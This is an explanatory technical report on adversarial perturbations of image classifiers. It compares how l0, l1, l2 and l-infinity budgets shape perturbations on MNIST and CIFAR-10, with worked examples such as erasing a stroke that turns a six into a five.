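# Stroke-erasing and spread-out adversarial perturbations in images, and what people see of them

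## Adversarial images and the ways to measure a perturbation

An adversarial perturbation is a small change that an attacker makes to an image so that a classifier mislabels it. In the best-known example, faint noise added to a photograph of a panda makes a neural network label it a "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, while people still see a panda. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) named such images "adversarial examples". Researchers study them partly for security and partly because they show how differently classifiers and people use the same picture. What a small perturbation looks like depends heavily on how its size is measured. Under some measures it can erase a pen stroke, while under others it can only add faint noise.

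### Images, classifiers and gradients

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers between 0 and 1, one for the brightness of each pixel. This report uses two datasets as running examples. The first is MNIST, which LeCun, Cortes and Burges describe in *The MNIST Database*. It contains 60,000 handwritten digits for training and 10,000 for testing, each a grey picture of 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 numbers. The files store whole numbers from 0 (background) to 255 (ink), and dividing by 255 gives the scale from 0 to 1. Most values are close to 0 or 1, with some greys along the edges of the strokes.

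CIFAR-10 consists of 60,000 colour photographs in ten classes, including airplanes, cats and trucks. Krizhevsky, Nair and Hinton explain in *The CIFAR-10 dataset* that each photograph measures 32 by 32 pixels and has 1,024 values each for red, green and blue, or 3,072 in all. The photographs have no ink or strokes, and their values can fall anywhere between the darkest and the brightest.

A classifier is a function f that takes the list x and returns a probability for each class. Its answer is the class with the highest probability. The loss L measures how badly the probabilities fit the correct label y. L is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class. For a picture of a six, the loss is about 0.11 if the classifier gives "six" a probability of 0.9, and about 4.6 if it gives "six" a probability of 0.01. Training adjusts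 the classifier's internal parameters to lower the average loss. An attacker keeps the parameters fixed and changes the pixels to raise the loss.

An attacker can use the input gradient to choose which pixels to alter. For each pixel, the gradient gives the rate at which the loss rises as that pixel brightens. A value of 2 means that brightening the pixel by 0.01 raises the loss by roughly 0.02, and a negative value means that darkening it raises the loss. Backpropagation, which is also used in training, computes the values for all pixels in one backward pass through the network. This computation requires the network's parameters, and attacks that use them are called white-box attacks.

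### The standard formulation

Szegedy and colleagues looked for the shortest perturbation that would produce a chosen wrong answer. Most later work fixes the length in advance. Write δ for the perturbation, the list of changes added to the pixel values, and ε for the budget, the largest length that δ may have. The attacker's problem is then:

maximise L(f(x + δ), y), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and every value of x + δ lying between 0 and 1.

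If the classifier gets x right but x + δ wrong, x + δ is an adversarial example. The double bars stand for a norm, which is a rule for measuring length. The definition is incomplete without a norm, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore treats the norm and the radius as part of the specification of robustness. A classifier can withstand every perturbation up to some l-infinity length and still fail against one with a small l2 length.

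The formula also assumes that no perturbation within the budget changes the true label, which is the name people give to the image after the perturbation. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) states this assumption explicitly, and the maximisation does not check whether it holds.

### Four lengths and their balls

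In a two-pixel image, one perturbation might change the pixels by 0.3 and −0.4, while another changes one pixel by 0.5 and leaves the other alone.

| Length | What it measures | Changes of 0.3 and −0.4 | Changes of 0.5 and 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| l0 | number of changed pixels | 2 | 1 |
| l1 | sum of the absolute changes | 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7 | 0.5 |
| l2 | square root of the summed squares | √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5 | √0.25 = 0.5 |
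| l-infinity | largest single change | 0.4 | 0.5 |

The two perturbations are equally long in l2. An l-infinity budget of 0.4 allows the two-pixel change and rules out the one-pixel change, and an l1 budget of 0.6 does the reverse. The number of changed pixels, l0, is not strictly a norm, because doubling a perturbation does not double it. For colour images, Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, count a pixel as changed if any of its three colour values differs, while other work counts each colour value separately.

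Mathematicians call the set of all perturbations within a budget a ball, whatever its shape. For a two-pixel image, one can draw the ball with the change to one pixel on the horizontal axis and the change to the other on the vertical axis.

- The l2 ball is a disc of radius ε.
- The l-infinity ball is a square with its sides parallel to the axes. At each corner both pixels change by the full ε.
- The l1 ball is a diamond with its corners on the axes, where one pixel takes the entire change.
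- The l0 ball for a budget of one pixel is the pair of axes themselves, a cross that extends as far as the pixel range allows.

For a 784-pixel digit, the l1 ball (the diamond) has 1,568 corners, two for each pixel, and the l∞ ball (the square, now a cube) has 2^784 corners. The l2 ball is round and has none. The position of the corners largely explains why the best perturbation has a different shape under each norm.

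### How the norms came into use

Szegedy and colleagues measured perturbations by their l2 length. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) switched to l-infinity, reasoning that a sensible classifier should not react to a perturbation whose every entry is smaller than the precision of the image, however many entries there are. An ordinary digital image stores 8 bits per pixel, so it discards anything finer than 1/255 of the brightness range.

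On MNIST they allowed a much larger perturbation, with an ε of 0.25, and justified it differently. They wrote that each pixel there roughly encodes "ink" or "no ink", and that people read the perturbed digits without difficulty. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) accepted, on similar grounds, that a smaller l-infinity limit of about 0.1 prevents changes to the true label on nearly binary images such as these.

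Papernot and colleagues argued for l0. Carlini and Wagner later built attacks for l0, l2 and l-infinity, because earlier papers had used all three. They declined to say which was best, writing that "no distance metric is a perfect measure of human perceptual similarity". Ten years on, the most popular attacks still use l2 and l-infinity for practical reasons, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026). In *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026) complain that researchers typically pick l1, l2 or l-infinity without investigating how the choice affects the structure of the perturbation.

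### Projected gradient descent and adversarial training

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, is the usual method for tackling the maximisation problem. The attacker starts from a random perturbation within the budget, computes the input gradient at the perturbed image and takes a small step that raises the loss. For l-infinity, the step moves every pixel by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of its gradient; for l2, it follows the gradient itself, rescaled to a fixed length. If the step exceeds the budget, the attacker projects the perturbation back to the nearest point within it. Under an l-infinity budget of 0.3, a pixel change of 0.31 goes back to 0.30. Under an l2 budget, the whole perturbation shrinks in proportion. The attacker then clips the pixel values to the range from 0 to 1 and takes the next step. The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues is the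 one-step version for l-infinity. PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst perturbation, but the results in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) offer some reassurance. From 100,000 random starting points around each of five images, PGD reached final losses that clustered tightly for each image, with no extreme outliers.

In adversarial training, the trainer runs this attack on the current model for each batch of training images, keeps the original labels on the perturbed images, and updates the parameters to lower the loss on them. The attacker maximises the loss over δ while the trainer minimises it over the parameters. Goodfellow and colleagues trained with their one-step attack, and the error rate on adversarial digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues used PGD under an l-infinity budget and reached more than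 89% accuracy on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR-10 against the strongest attacks they tried. A model is robust if, for a large share of images, its answer stays correct under every perturbation within a stated budget. Because the perturbed images keep their original labels, training also assumes that perturbations don't change the true label. If a perturbation has turned one digit into another, the model learns the wrong label for it.

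### A six that becomes a five

In a handwritten six from MNIST, the pen line comes down from the top and curls into a closed loop at the bottom. Setting the ink pixels to 0 on the lower left, where the stroke closes the loop, turns the six into a rather rounded five. This perturbation changes a few pixels by nearly the whole range and leaves most of the picture alone, so whether it fits within a budget depends on the norm used to measure it. Tramèr and colleagues show a real example of this kind, in which changing 20 of an image's 784 pixels turns a three into a five.

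If a perturbation makes an image of a six look like a five, a classifier that labels it a five is correct, but it still counts as fooled under the standard formulation. *Adversarial Robustness Assessment* (2019) uses the term "false adversarial samples" for images that a small but concentrated change has made unrecognisable or turned into examples of another class.

The erased stroke has three properties that people often run together:

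- A perturbation is *concentrated* if it puts most of its change into few pixels. Its opposite is a spread-out perturbation, which changes most pixels by similar small amounts.
- A perturbation is *semantic* if it alters features by which people name the picture, such as a stroke of a digit.
- A perturbation is *visible* if people can notice it, whether or not it changes what they call the picture.

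None of these implies another. Concentration is the easiest to compute, because it depends only on the perturbation. One measure of it is the effective support, which is the square of the l1 length divided by the square of the l2 length. If k pixels change by the same amount, the effective support is k. In the two-pixel example, changing one pixel by 0.5 gives an effective support of 1, and changing the two pixels by 0.3 and −0.4 gives 1.96, even though the l2 lengths are equal.

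Attacks with the same l1 budget can succeed with more or less concentrated perturbations. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, fixed the l1 budget of three attacks and capped the change to any single value. Across 18 combinations of attack, dataset and ordinarily trained model, the attacks kept a median of 97% of their success under caps of at most 32/255, while their median effective support nearly tripled. Results were more mixed for adversarially trained models.

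A few bright dots in the corner of the six are concentrated and visible, but the digit is still a six. Dots with a brightness of only 1/255 are just as concentrated, but nobody will see them. Noise with an l-infinity length of 0.25 over a whole digit is spread out and plainly visible, but people still read the digit correctly.

A semantic perturbation can also be spread out. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple, a change of l2 length 19 that covers the whole bird. The original photograph still shows a goldfinch after random noise of the same l2 length is scattered over it.

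A perturbation can be semantic without being visible. Darkening the stroke that closes the six's loop by 1/255 alters the feature that separates a six from a five, but by too little for anyone to notice. Even when the stroke is fully erased, the change is visible mainly to someone who can compare the result with the original. A person who sees only the result may read it as an ordinary five.

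## How much of a stroke each budget can erase

Suppose the stroke that closes the six's loop covers eight pixels at full brightness, on a background of 0. The number eight is invented but plausible. According to *Robust Classification using Robust Feature Augmentation* (2019), about 82% of MNIST pixels lie near 0 and 8% near 1. An average digit therefore has roughly 63 bright pixels, and the stroke would make up about an eighth of them.

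If k pixels change by c each, the l0 length is k, the l1 length is k × c, the l2 length is c × √k and the l-infinity length is c. A single pixel that goes from full brightness to none therefore has a length of 1 under all four measures. The same formulas give the lengths of four perturbations of the six:

| Perturbation | l0 | l1 | l2 | l-infinity | Does the digit's name change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
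| (a) Erase the eight-pixel stroke | 8 | 8 | 2.83 | 1 | Yes, to "five" |
| (b) Change every pixel by 0.3 | 784 | 235.2 | 8.4 | 0.3 | No |
| (c) Light eight scattered background pixels | 8 | 8 | 2.83 | 1 | No |
| (d) Change every pixel by 0.1 | 784 | 78.4 | 2.8 | 0.1 | No |

On a purely black-and-white digit, rows (b) and (d) each describe exactly one picture, because a pixel at 0 can only brighten and a pixel at 1 can only darken. In (b) the ink falls to 0.7 and the background rises to 0.3, which gives a faded six. Speckled noise within the same l-infinity budget has to leave some pixels alone or change them by less, so its l2 length is below 8.4.

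### Which change counts as larger

The perturbation that erases the stroke has about a third of the l2 norm of one that changes every pixel by 0.3. The gap is wider in l1, at 8 against 235.2. But its l-infinity norm is more than three times as large.

An l2 budget must be at least 8.4 to allow (b). Each fully erased pixel adds 1 to the squared length, and 8.4 squared is about 70, so the same budget would also let an attacker erase about 70 bright pixels. The average digit has fewer than that, so only the grey edges of its strokes would be left.

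Rows (a) and (d) have nearly the same l2 length. An l2 budget of 2.83 allows both a slight fading of the whole picture, which any good classifier should ignore, and the removal of the stroke, which turns the six into a five. A classifier whose label stays the same under every perturbation up to that length will label the five a six.

People often convert between l-infinity and l2 budgets by multiplying or dividing by the square root of the number of pixels, which is 28 for MNIST. For example, a change of 0.1 at every pixel has an l2 length of 28 × 0.1 = 2.8. The conversion matches lengths only when every pixel changes by the same amount. An l2 budget of 2.8 allows every perturbation with an l-infinity length of 0.1, but it also allows switching seven pixels fully on or off, which has an l-infinity length of 1.

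### Position makes no difference

Rows (a) and (c) agree in every column, though one turns the six into a five and the other adds eight specks to a six. The l0, l1, l2 and l-infinity norms depend only on the sizes of the changes, not on their signs or which pixels they affect, so none of them can separate the two rows. A combination of these norms, such as the capped l1 budgets of Shirian and colleagues, can't separate them either. With an l1 budget of 8 and a cap of 32/255, an attacker would have to change at least 64 pixels to use the full budget, which rules out both (a) and (c).

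Borji (2022), in *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, makes this complaint about norms in general: they treat all pixels alike, although pixels on edges matter more to people. He also gives the opposite case, in which a slight shift or rotation produces a large distance but hardly changes the picture for a person. Suppose a "one" is drawn as an upright bar two pixels wide and 20 pixels tall, then moved one pixel to the right. The digit is still a one, but 20 pixels go dark and 20 light up, so the l2 length of the change is √40, or 6.3, more than twice that of the erased stroke.

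A weighted norm could give more weight to changes in the pixels that matter, but those pixels differ from image to image, and finding them requires knowing what makes this picture a six. Tramèr and colleagues formalized this difficulty. They call a distance aligned with human labels if, from any starting image, every image with the same label is nearer than every image with a different one. Anyone who had such a distance could label any new picture correctly by finding its nearest labelled neighbour, so building the distance is as hard as solving the classification task perfectly.

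Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, give a stronger example than the goldfinch and the pineapple. In a picture of a tennis ball from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, a nearly imperceptible perturbation had an l2 length of 24.3, while removing the ball needed a perturbation of only 23.2. They concede that the example is a little ambiguous because the photograph contains a second object. A longer perturbation can be harder to see if it is spread out. At the common ImageNet size of 224 by 224 pixels, a length of 24.3 spread evenly over all three colours changes each value by about 16/255. If the same length is confined to a ball that fills a small part of the frame, the changes can be several times as large.

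### What an l-infinity budget allows on MNIST

In *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) tested digit classifiers with an l-infinity budget of 0.3, an l2 budget of 1.5 and an l0 budget of 12 pixels. These three budgets affect the eight-pixel stroke differently.

Under the l-infinity budget, the stroke can fall from 1.0 to 0.7 and the surrounding background can rise from 0 to 0.3. The contrast between them shrinks from 1 to 0.4, but the stroke remains. A program can recover the original digit by setting every pixel below 0.5 to 0 and every other pixel to 1.

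Real digits have some grey pixels, so the repair is imperfect. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) gives the figures: in an average MNIST image, over 80% of the pixels are exactly 0 or 1, and only 6% lie between 0.2 and 0.8. A change of 0.3 can push only pixels in that middle range across the threshold. Six per cent is about 47 pixels. The paper put this rounding step in front of an ordinary network that had never seen an adversarial example. An iterated version of the fast gradient sign method, with a budget of 0.3, then caused at most 11.4% errors, which is close to what Mądry and colleagues achieved by adversarial training. (Their trained network turned out to have learned thresholds of its own.)

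The 11.4% was optimistic. When Schott and colleagues attacked a similar rounding network with a larger collection of methods, its accuracy at 0.3 fell to 64%, still far above the 0% of the same kind of network without rounding. They also recorded the median length of the shortest successful perturbation, the length at which half the images have failed. Rounding raised this median from 0.08 to 0.34 in l-infinity but didn't help in l2, where the median fell from 1.1 to 0.9.

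The threshold explains the difference. Without rounding, lighting a background pixel fully takes a change of 1. With rounding, a change of 0.5 is enough, because the classifier rounds the pixel up to 1. Schott and colleagues used this to shrink their perturbations by moving changed pixels back to exactly 0.5. An l2 budget of 1.5 allows nine such changes, since 9 × 0.5² = 2.25 = 1.5², but an l-infinity budget of 0.3 allows none, because no pixel can change by more than 0.3.

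Small changes outside the l-infinity budget also defeat rounding and adversarial training. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, rotating images by 20 degrees before the attack reduced the accuracy of both the rounding network and the adversarially trained one to 65%, although rotation alone caused an error rate below 5%. Also flipping five random pixels reduced the accuracy of both networks to below 50%. Flipping five pixels is a change with an l2 length of only 2.24 but an l-infinity length of 1.

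Rounding doesn't always return the picture that people see, because an attacker can draw new strokes at just under half brightness, which rounding erases. Jacobsen and colleagues show a "one" and a "four" that look quite different to a person but become identical after thresholding at 0.5. A classifier that thresholds this way is very robust in l-infinity but misses strokes that anyone can read. Some edits within budgets of 0.3 and 0.4 change what people call a digit, so people may not read a digit the same way even if its original ink survives.

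A budget of 0.5 removes all protection. An attacker can darken the ink to 0.5 and brighten the background to 0.5, which leaves a uniform grey square. This works for any image, since no value between 0 and 1 is more than 0.5 from the middle. Every digit can be turned into the same square, so a classifier has to give them all the same answer. With ten classes of similar size, it can be right about a tenth of the time.

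Mądry and colleagues used the argument against an earlier paper that had reported 70% accuracy under changes of up to 0.7. No classifier can reach that accuracy against a competent attacker. The earlier paper had tested its model only with the one-step fast gradient sign method, which had evidently missed the grey square. The checklist in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) includes a test that can catch this kind of mistake. At high distortion, a model's accuracy should fall to that of random guessing, and if it stays higher, the attack is probably too weak.

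### What l2 and l0 budgets allow on MNIST

The l2 budget of 1.5 limits the perturbation to a squared length of 2.25. The attacker can erase two full-ink pixels and use the remaining 0.25 to dim a third by half, or instead dim nine pixels by half. If the attacker spreads the change evenly over the eight pixels of the closing stroke, each one drops by 0.53, to a brightness of 0.47. A person would most likely still see a grey stroke closing the loop, but the rounding network would set all eight pixels to 0 and classify the digit as a five.

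An l2 budget of 1.5 is a little more than half of the 2.83 needed to erase the stroke. The picture halfway between the original six and the five left by the erasure has the stroke at 0.5, and its l2 distance from each is 1.41. An attacker with a budget of 1.5 can therefore reach this picture from either side. A classifier can't label it both a six and a five, so it must fail on at least one of the two originals. The grey square is the same argument in l-infinity, where a budget of 0.5 is half the greatest possible distance between two images. However, a test set need not contain both members of such a pair, so measured accuracy can be higher than this argument suggests.

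Real digits seem harder to convert than the invented six. When Tramèr and colleagues searched for small l0 edits that make people read a different digit, their successful edits changed 25.9 pixels on average, with a median of 25. Jacobsen and colleagues, who describe the procedure in more detail, kept only pixels that differed by more than 0.5 between the two digits. Twenty-five such changes have an l2 length between 2.5 and 5, which exceeds a budget of 1.5. An l0 budget of 12 is enough to erase the invented six's eight-pixel stroke, but it covers only about half of the median real edit. These edits were sufficient to change the digit people read, but a better search might find smaller ones.

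Larger l2 budgets reach that range. A budget of 4 is enough to fully change 16 pixels, twice as many as in the closing stroke. Mądry and colleagues printed a sample of digits perturbed within this budget. Their own impression was that people would misread them too, but they did not test this on readers.

### The same sums for CIFAR-10

The usual l-infinity budget for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, or 0.031. Changing all 3,072 values of a photograph by that much gives an l2 length of 0.031 × √3072 = 1.74. The usual l2 budget is 0.5, less than a third of that. The two budgets are not meant to be equivalent, and *RobustBench* (2020), a public ranking of robust models, keeps a separate leaderboard for l2 attacks.

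A colour pixel has three values, so turning one white pixel black is a change of length √3, or 1.73. This is almost exactly the length of the 8/255 change to the whole photograph, and well over the l2 budget of 0.5. Darkening one white pixel to 0.71 in each colour uses that whole budget, so an attacker who does this can change nothing else.

Neither budget comes close to erasing an object. Suppose an object covers 10 by 10 pixels, about a tenth of the frame, and differs from its surroundings by 0.3 in every value. Painting it over with the colour of its surroundings would take an l2 length of 0.3 × √300, or 5.2, which is ten times the l2 budget. That budget allows a change of only 0.029, or about 7/255, to each of the object's values. For an object of this size, the l2 and l-infinity budgets permit nearly the same amount of fading.

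On regions smaller than about 85 pixels, an l2 budget of 0.5 permits a larger change per value than an l-infinity budget of 8/255 does, and on larger regions it permits a smaller one. Spread over the whole photograph, the l2 budget allows a change of 2.3/255 per value. Within these budgets, an attacker can remove only faint or tiny things from a CIFAR-10 photograph. The l2 budget could erase a glint of a few pixels, and the l-infinity budget could erase a shadow that differs from its surroundings by a few 255ths.

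### A six that needs only one pixel

In *A general metric for identifying adversarial images*, a preprint mostly about detecting attacks, Kumar (2018) shows two pictures that differ in one pixel. He presents the first as a six and the second as a five, and says they differ by less than 1% "in the L2 sense". He concludes that one pixel can dramatically alter human perception, much as it can fool a neural network. His evidence is the pair of pictures, and he reports no test on viewers.

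The claim is plausible for a coarse enough drawing. On a grid three pixels wide and five high, the usual block-letter six and five differ only in the lower-left square, which closes the loop of the six. Erasing that square is a change of length 1 in all four measures. The claim is less plausible for handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels, where the median is 25 pixels. Kumar's example shows that one pixel can hold a whole distinguishing feature, but it gives no reason to expect this in ordinary MNIST images.

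The meaning of the 1% also depends on whether it compares l2 lengths or squared lengths. Changing one pixel by 1 changes the image by less than 1% of its l2 length only if that length is over 100, which takes more than 10,000 fully bright pixels. If the percentage compares squared lengths, just over 100 bright pixels are enough, and a white background can contain that many. The percentage can therefore be small because the background is bright, regardless of how much the missing pixel changes the digit.

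Resolution also changes the absolute lengths. Doubling the width and height of the 28-by-28 six enlarges its closing stroke from 8 pixels to 32. The l0 and l1 lengths of erasing the stroke rise from 8 to 32, and the l2 length rises from 2.83 to 5.66, but the l-infinity length stays at 1. The same l2 budget therefore erases a smaller fraction of the stroke in a larger picture.

### Size, contrast and budget

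A norm's ability to erase a feature depends on how many pixels the feature covers, how strongly it stands out, and how large the budget is. For a feature of k pixels that differs from its background by a contrast of c, complete erasure requires an l0 budget of k, an l1 budget of k × c, an l2 budget of c × √k or an l-infinity budget of c. With the MNIST budgets of Schott and colleagues, the largest features that an attacker can erase while leaving the background alone are these:

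| Contrast of the feature | l0 budget of 12 | l2 budget of 1.5 | l-infinity budget of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (full ink) | 12 pixels | 2 pixels | none |
| 0.5 | 12 pixels | 9 pixels | none |
| 0.3 | 12 pixels | 25 pixels | any size |
| 0.1 | 12 pixels | 225 pixels | any size |

If the attacker also changes the background, an l-infinity budget of 0.3 can hide features with a contrast of up to 0.6, because the feature and the background can each move 0.3 toward the other. It cannot hide a full-ink stroke, however small. It can erase a faint pencil line with a contrast of 0.3 even if the line crosses the entire picture, while an l2 budget of 1.5 can erase only 25 pixels of that line.

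## Why each norm gives the best perturbation a different shape

For a small perturbation, the change in the loss is roughly a weighted sum of the changes to the pixels, and the weights are the input gradient. With g for the list of gradient values,

L(f(x + δ), y) ≈ L(f(x), y) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ.

The attacker can't change the first term on the right, so they maximise the rest, which is the perturbation's gain. They lose little by using this approximation when the budget is small. According to *Improved robustness to adversarial examples using Lipschitz regularization of the loss* (2018), the perturbation with the largest gain under l2 or l-infinity produces a loss within order ε² of the true maximum. Halving the budget halves the gain but cuts this shortfall to about a quarter.

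Under every norm, the attacker should brighten pixels with a positive gradient and darken pixels with a negative one. The norms differ in how much a change of a given size counts toward the limit on the perturbation.

### The best perturbation under each norm

The l-infinity length of a perturbation is its largest change to any single pixel, so under a budget of ε, each pixel can change by up to ε regardless of how much the others change. Even a pixel with very little influence is therefore worth changing by the full ε. The best perturbation is ε times the sign of g, which is +ε where the gradient is positive and −ε where it is negative.

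Under l1, the pixels share one budget, and a unit of change uses the same amount of it at every pixel. The attacker therefore gains the most by using the whole budget on the pixel with the largest absolute gradient. If several pixels tie for the largest, the attacker gains the same from any division of the budget among them, as *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (2019) points out.

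Under l2, the pixels also share a budget, but a change of δᵢ uses up δᵢ² of the squared budget, so each further increment uses more in proportion to the change already made. The first increment at any pixel uses almost none, so every pixel with a nonzero gradient gets some change. At the best perturbation, the last bit of budget gains the same amount at every pixel, since otherwise the attacker could do better by moving some budget from one pixel to another. This requires gᵢ/δᵢ to be the same everywhere, so the best perturbation is ε g divided by the l2 length of g.

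The same argument works for any p above 1. The lp length is the p-th root of the summed p-th powers of the absolute changes, and it approaches the l-infinity length as p grows. An increment at pixel i now costs an amount proportional to |δᵢ|^(p−1). Balancing that cost against |gᵢ| makes the size of the change proportional to |gᵢ|^(1/(p−1)). Lyu, Huang and Liang (2015), in *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples*, derived the full formula:

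δᵢ = ε × sign(gᵢ) × (|gᵢ| / ‖g‖_q)^(1/(p−1)), where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

The resulting gain is ε‖g‖_q. This equals ε times the gradient's l1 norm under an l-infinity budget, its l2 norm under an l2 budget, and its largest absolute entry under an l1 budget.

The exponent 1/(p−1) sets the shape. Suppose one pixel has four times as much influence as another. Under l-infinity the exponent is 0, so both change equally. The more influential pixel changes twice as much at p = 3, four times as much at p = 2, 16 times as much at p = 1.5, and about a million times as much at p = 1.1.

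The shapes of the balls from the first section lead to the same answers. A linear function reaches its maximum over a cube (the l∞ ball) or a diamond (the l1 ball) at a corner. The l2 ball is round, so the best point lies in the direction of the gradient.

### A four-pixel example

Take an image of four pixels with gradient g = (4, 2, 1, 1) and a budget of ε = 1, and ignore the limits on pixel values for now.

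| Norm | Best perturbation | Gain | Effective support |
|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 8 | 4 |
| p = 3 | (0.85, 0.60, 0.43, 0.43) | 5.48 | 3.7 |
| l2 | (0.85, 0.43, 0.21, 0.21) | 4.69 | 2.9 |
| p = 1.5 | (0.91, 0.23, 0.06, 0.06) | 4.20 | 1.8 |
| l1 | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 4 | 1 |

A budget of 1 allows much more change under l-infinity than under l2, so the larger gain under l-infinity doesn't make it the more efficient choice. Each shape is best only under its own norm. For example, the l-infinity solution has an l2 length of 2, and halving it to fit an l2 budget of 1 leaves a gain of 4, less than the l2 solution's 4.69.

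Mehouachi and Jabari (2025), in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, measure the difference between the l2 and l-infinity solutions by the angle between them, whose cosine is the square root of the gradient's effective support divided by the number of pixels. Here the cosine is √(2.9/4), or 0.85, so the angle is about 31 degrees. If all gradient values had the same size, the angle would be zero and the two norms would give the same shape. For a digit of 784 pixels whose gradient has an effective support of 50, the angle is about 75 degrees, so the two perturbations have little in common.

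If a classifier's gradient on the handwritten six has size 1 at each of the eight stroke pixels and 0.1 at each of the other 776, the best perturbation with an l2 budget of 1.5 changes each stroke pixel by 0.38 and each other pixel by 0.04. The stroke then accounts for 51% of the gain. With an l-infinity budget, the best perturbation changes every pixel equally, and 91% of the gain comes from outside the stroke because there are so many more pixels there. At p = 1.5, 91% of the gain comes from the stroke. Real classifiers may have quite different gradients, depending on their training.

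In an example from Lyu and colleagues, the best l2 perturbation does follow the strokes. They computed perturbations with an l2 length of 1 for MNIST digits and a small neural network, and the perturbed digits looked much like the originals. When they lengthened the perturbations to 10, a six lost one part of its line, gained another and became a five. A length of 10 is enough to switch 100 pixels fully on or off, so the example shows the perturbation's direction but not what a perturbation of the usual size can do.

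### Why tiny changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues based their linear explanation of adversarial examples on the l-infinity gain. If the gradient has n entries with an average size of m, the gain is ε × m × n. The gain therefore grows with the number of pixels, while the l-infinity length stays at ε.

For example, if the average gradient is 0.01 and every value changes by 1/255, the smallest step that an 8-bit image can store, each change raises the loss by about 0.00004 on average. An MNIST digit has 784 values, so changing them all raises the loss by 0.03. For a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 values, the increase is 5.9. If the linear estimate held that far, an increase of 5.9 would cut the probability of the correct class from nearly 1 to about 0.3%.

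Random noise of the same size doesn't have this effect, because its increases and decreases mostly cancel. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that its expected gain is zero. They also trained a network on digits with random changes of plus or minus ε, and it still misclassified 86.2% of the digits perturbed by the fast gradient sign method, almost as many as an ordinary network and far more than an adversarially trained one.

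They also tested logistic regression, for which the sign of the gradient is exactly the most damaging l-infinity perturbation, because the model computes one weighted sum of the pixels. Their model told threes from sevens with an error rate of 1.6%, which the perturbation raised to 99% at an ε of 0.25. The perturbation is the same pattern for every three and the reverse pattern for every seven, and people can't easily see anything in it related to threes or sevens. Taking the sign discards the sizes of the weights, so a pixel that barely matters changes as much as one in the middle of a distinguishing stroke.

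The growth with n depends on the average gradient staying the same as images get larger. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) proves that for many common architectures the average gradient shrinks, at least before training, because the summed absolute gradient grows only as the square root of the number of inputs. Going from 784 values to 150,528 multiplies the number of inputs by 192 but the l-infinity gain by only about 14. If such a gradient is evenly spread, its l2 length doesn't grow, so a fixed l2 budget gains no more on a large image than on a small one.

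Researchers disagree about whether deep networks are linear enough for this explanation to hold. Many networks are piecewise linear, which means they follow one linear function within each of many small regions. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) traced the straight line from an image to its adversarial version and found that it crossed many regions. Lines in the direction of the fast gradient sign method also tended to cross more regions than random lines did. The paper concludes that this contradicts the linear explanation. The finding does refute the assumption that the network is exactly linear around an image. But neighbouring regions can have similar slopes, so the number of crossings doesn't measure how far the actual rise in the loss falls short of the linear estimate.

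### What the pixel range changes

Pixel values have to stay between 0 and 1, so a white pixel can't brighten, whatever its gradient. Under l-infinity, each pixel moves by ε, or less if it reaches 0 or 1 first. Clipping the finished perturbation is enough to find the best one, because moving one pixel less doesn't let another move more.

When pixels share a budget, clipping leaves part of it unused. In the four-pixel example, suppose the first pixel starts at 0.5 and the others at 0. The l2 solution would raise the first pixel by 0.85, but that pixel can rise by only 0.5. With clipping, the gain is 3.28. If the attacker instead gives the unused budget to the other pixels, the perturbation becomes (0.5, 0.71, 0.35, 0.35) and the gain rises to 4.12.

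Boreiko, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space*, solved this problem for every p above 1. Each pixel changes in proportion to |gᵢ|^(1/(p−1)) until it runs out of room, and a common scale factor ensures that the perturbation uses the whole budget if the image has room for it. (Duhme and colleagues print the same solution without the exponent, presumably by a slip. Without it, every p would give the l2 shape.)

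The pixel range matters most under l1, where it rules out changing only one pixel for any budget above 1. The attacker changes the most influential pixel as far as the range allows, then the next, until the budget runs out. In *Mind the Box*, Croce and Hein (2021) calculated that an l1 budget of 12, which is common for CIFAR-10, changes 24.7 values on average in simulated images of about CIFAR-10's size with uniformly random pixel values. A random value can change by one half on average before it reaches its limit, so a budget of 12 should cover about 24 of them.

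On a black-and-white digit, a pixel can change by 1 in one direction and not at all in the other. An l1 budget of 8 is therefore enough to switch eight pixels. If the closing stroke of the six contains the eight most influential pixels that can still change in the direction that helps the attack, the best l1 perturbation erases the stroke and changes nothing else.

### What repeated steps change

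The gradient changes as the image changes, so an attack that takes several steps recomputes it each time. Mehouachi and Jabari show that if the loss is convex near the image, the best perturbation, where the steps should end up, obeys the same formula as before, but with the gradient taken at the perturbed image instead of the original. Each norm therefore still gives the perturbation the same kind of shape. Under l-infinity, for instance, every pixel that still has a nonzero gradient at the end should have changed by the full ε. An attack that stops early may leave some pixels changed by less than ε, because their gradients changed sign along the way.

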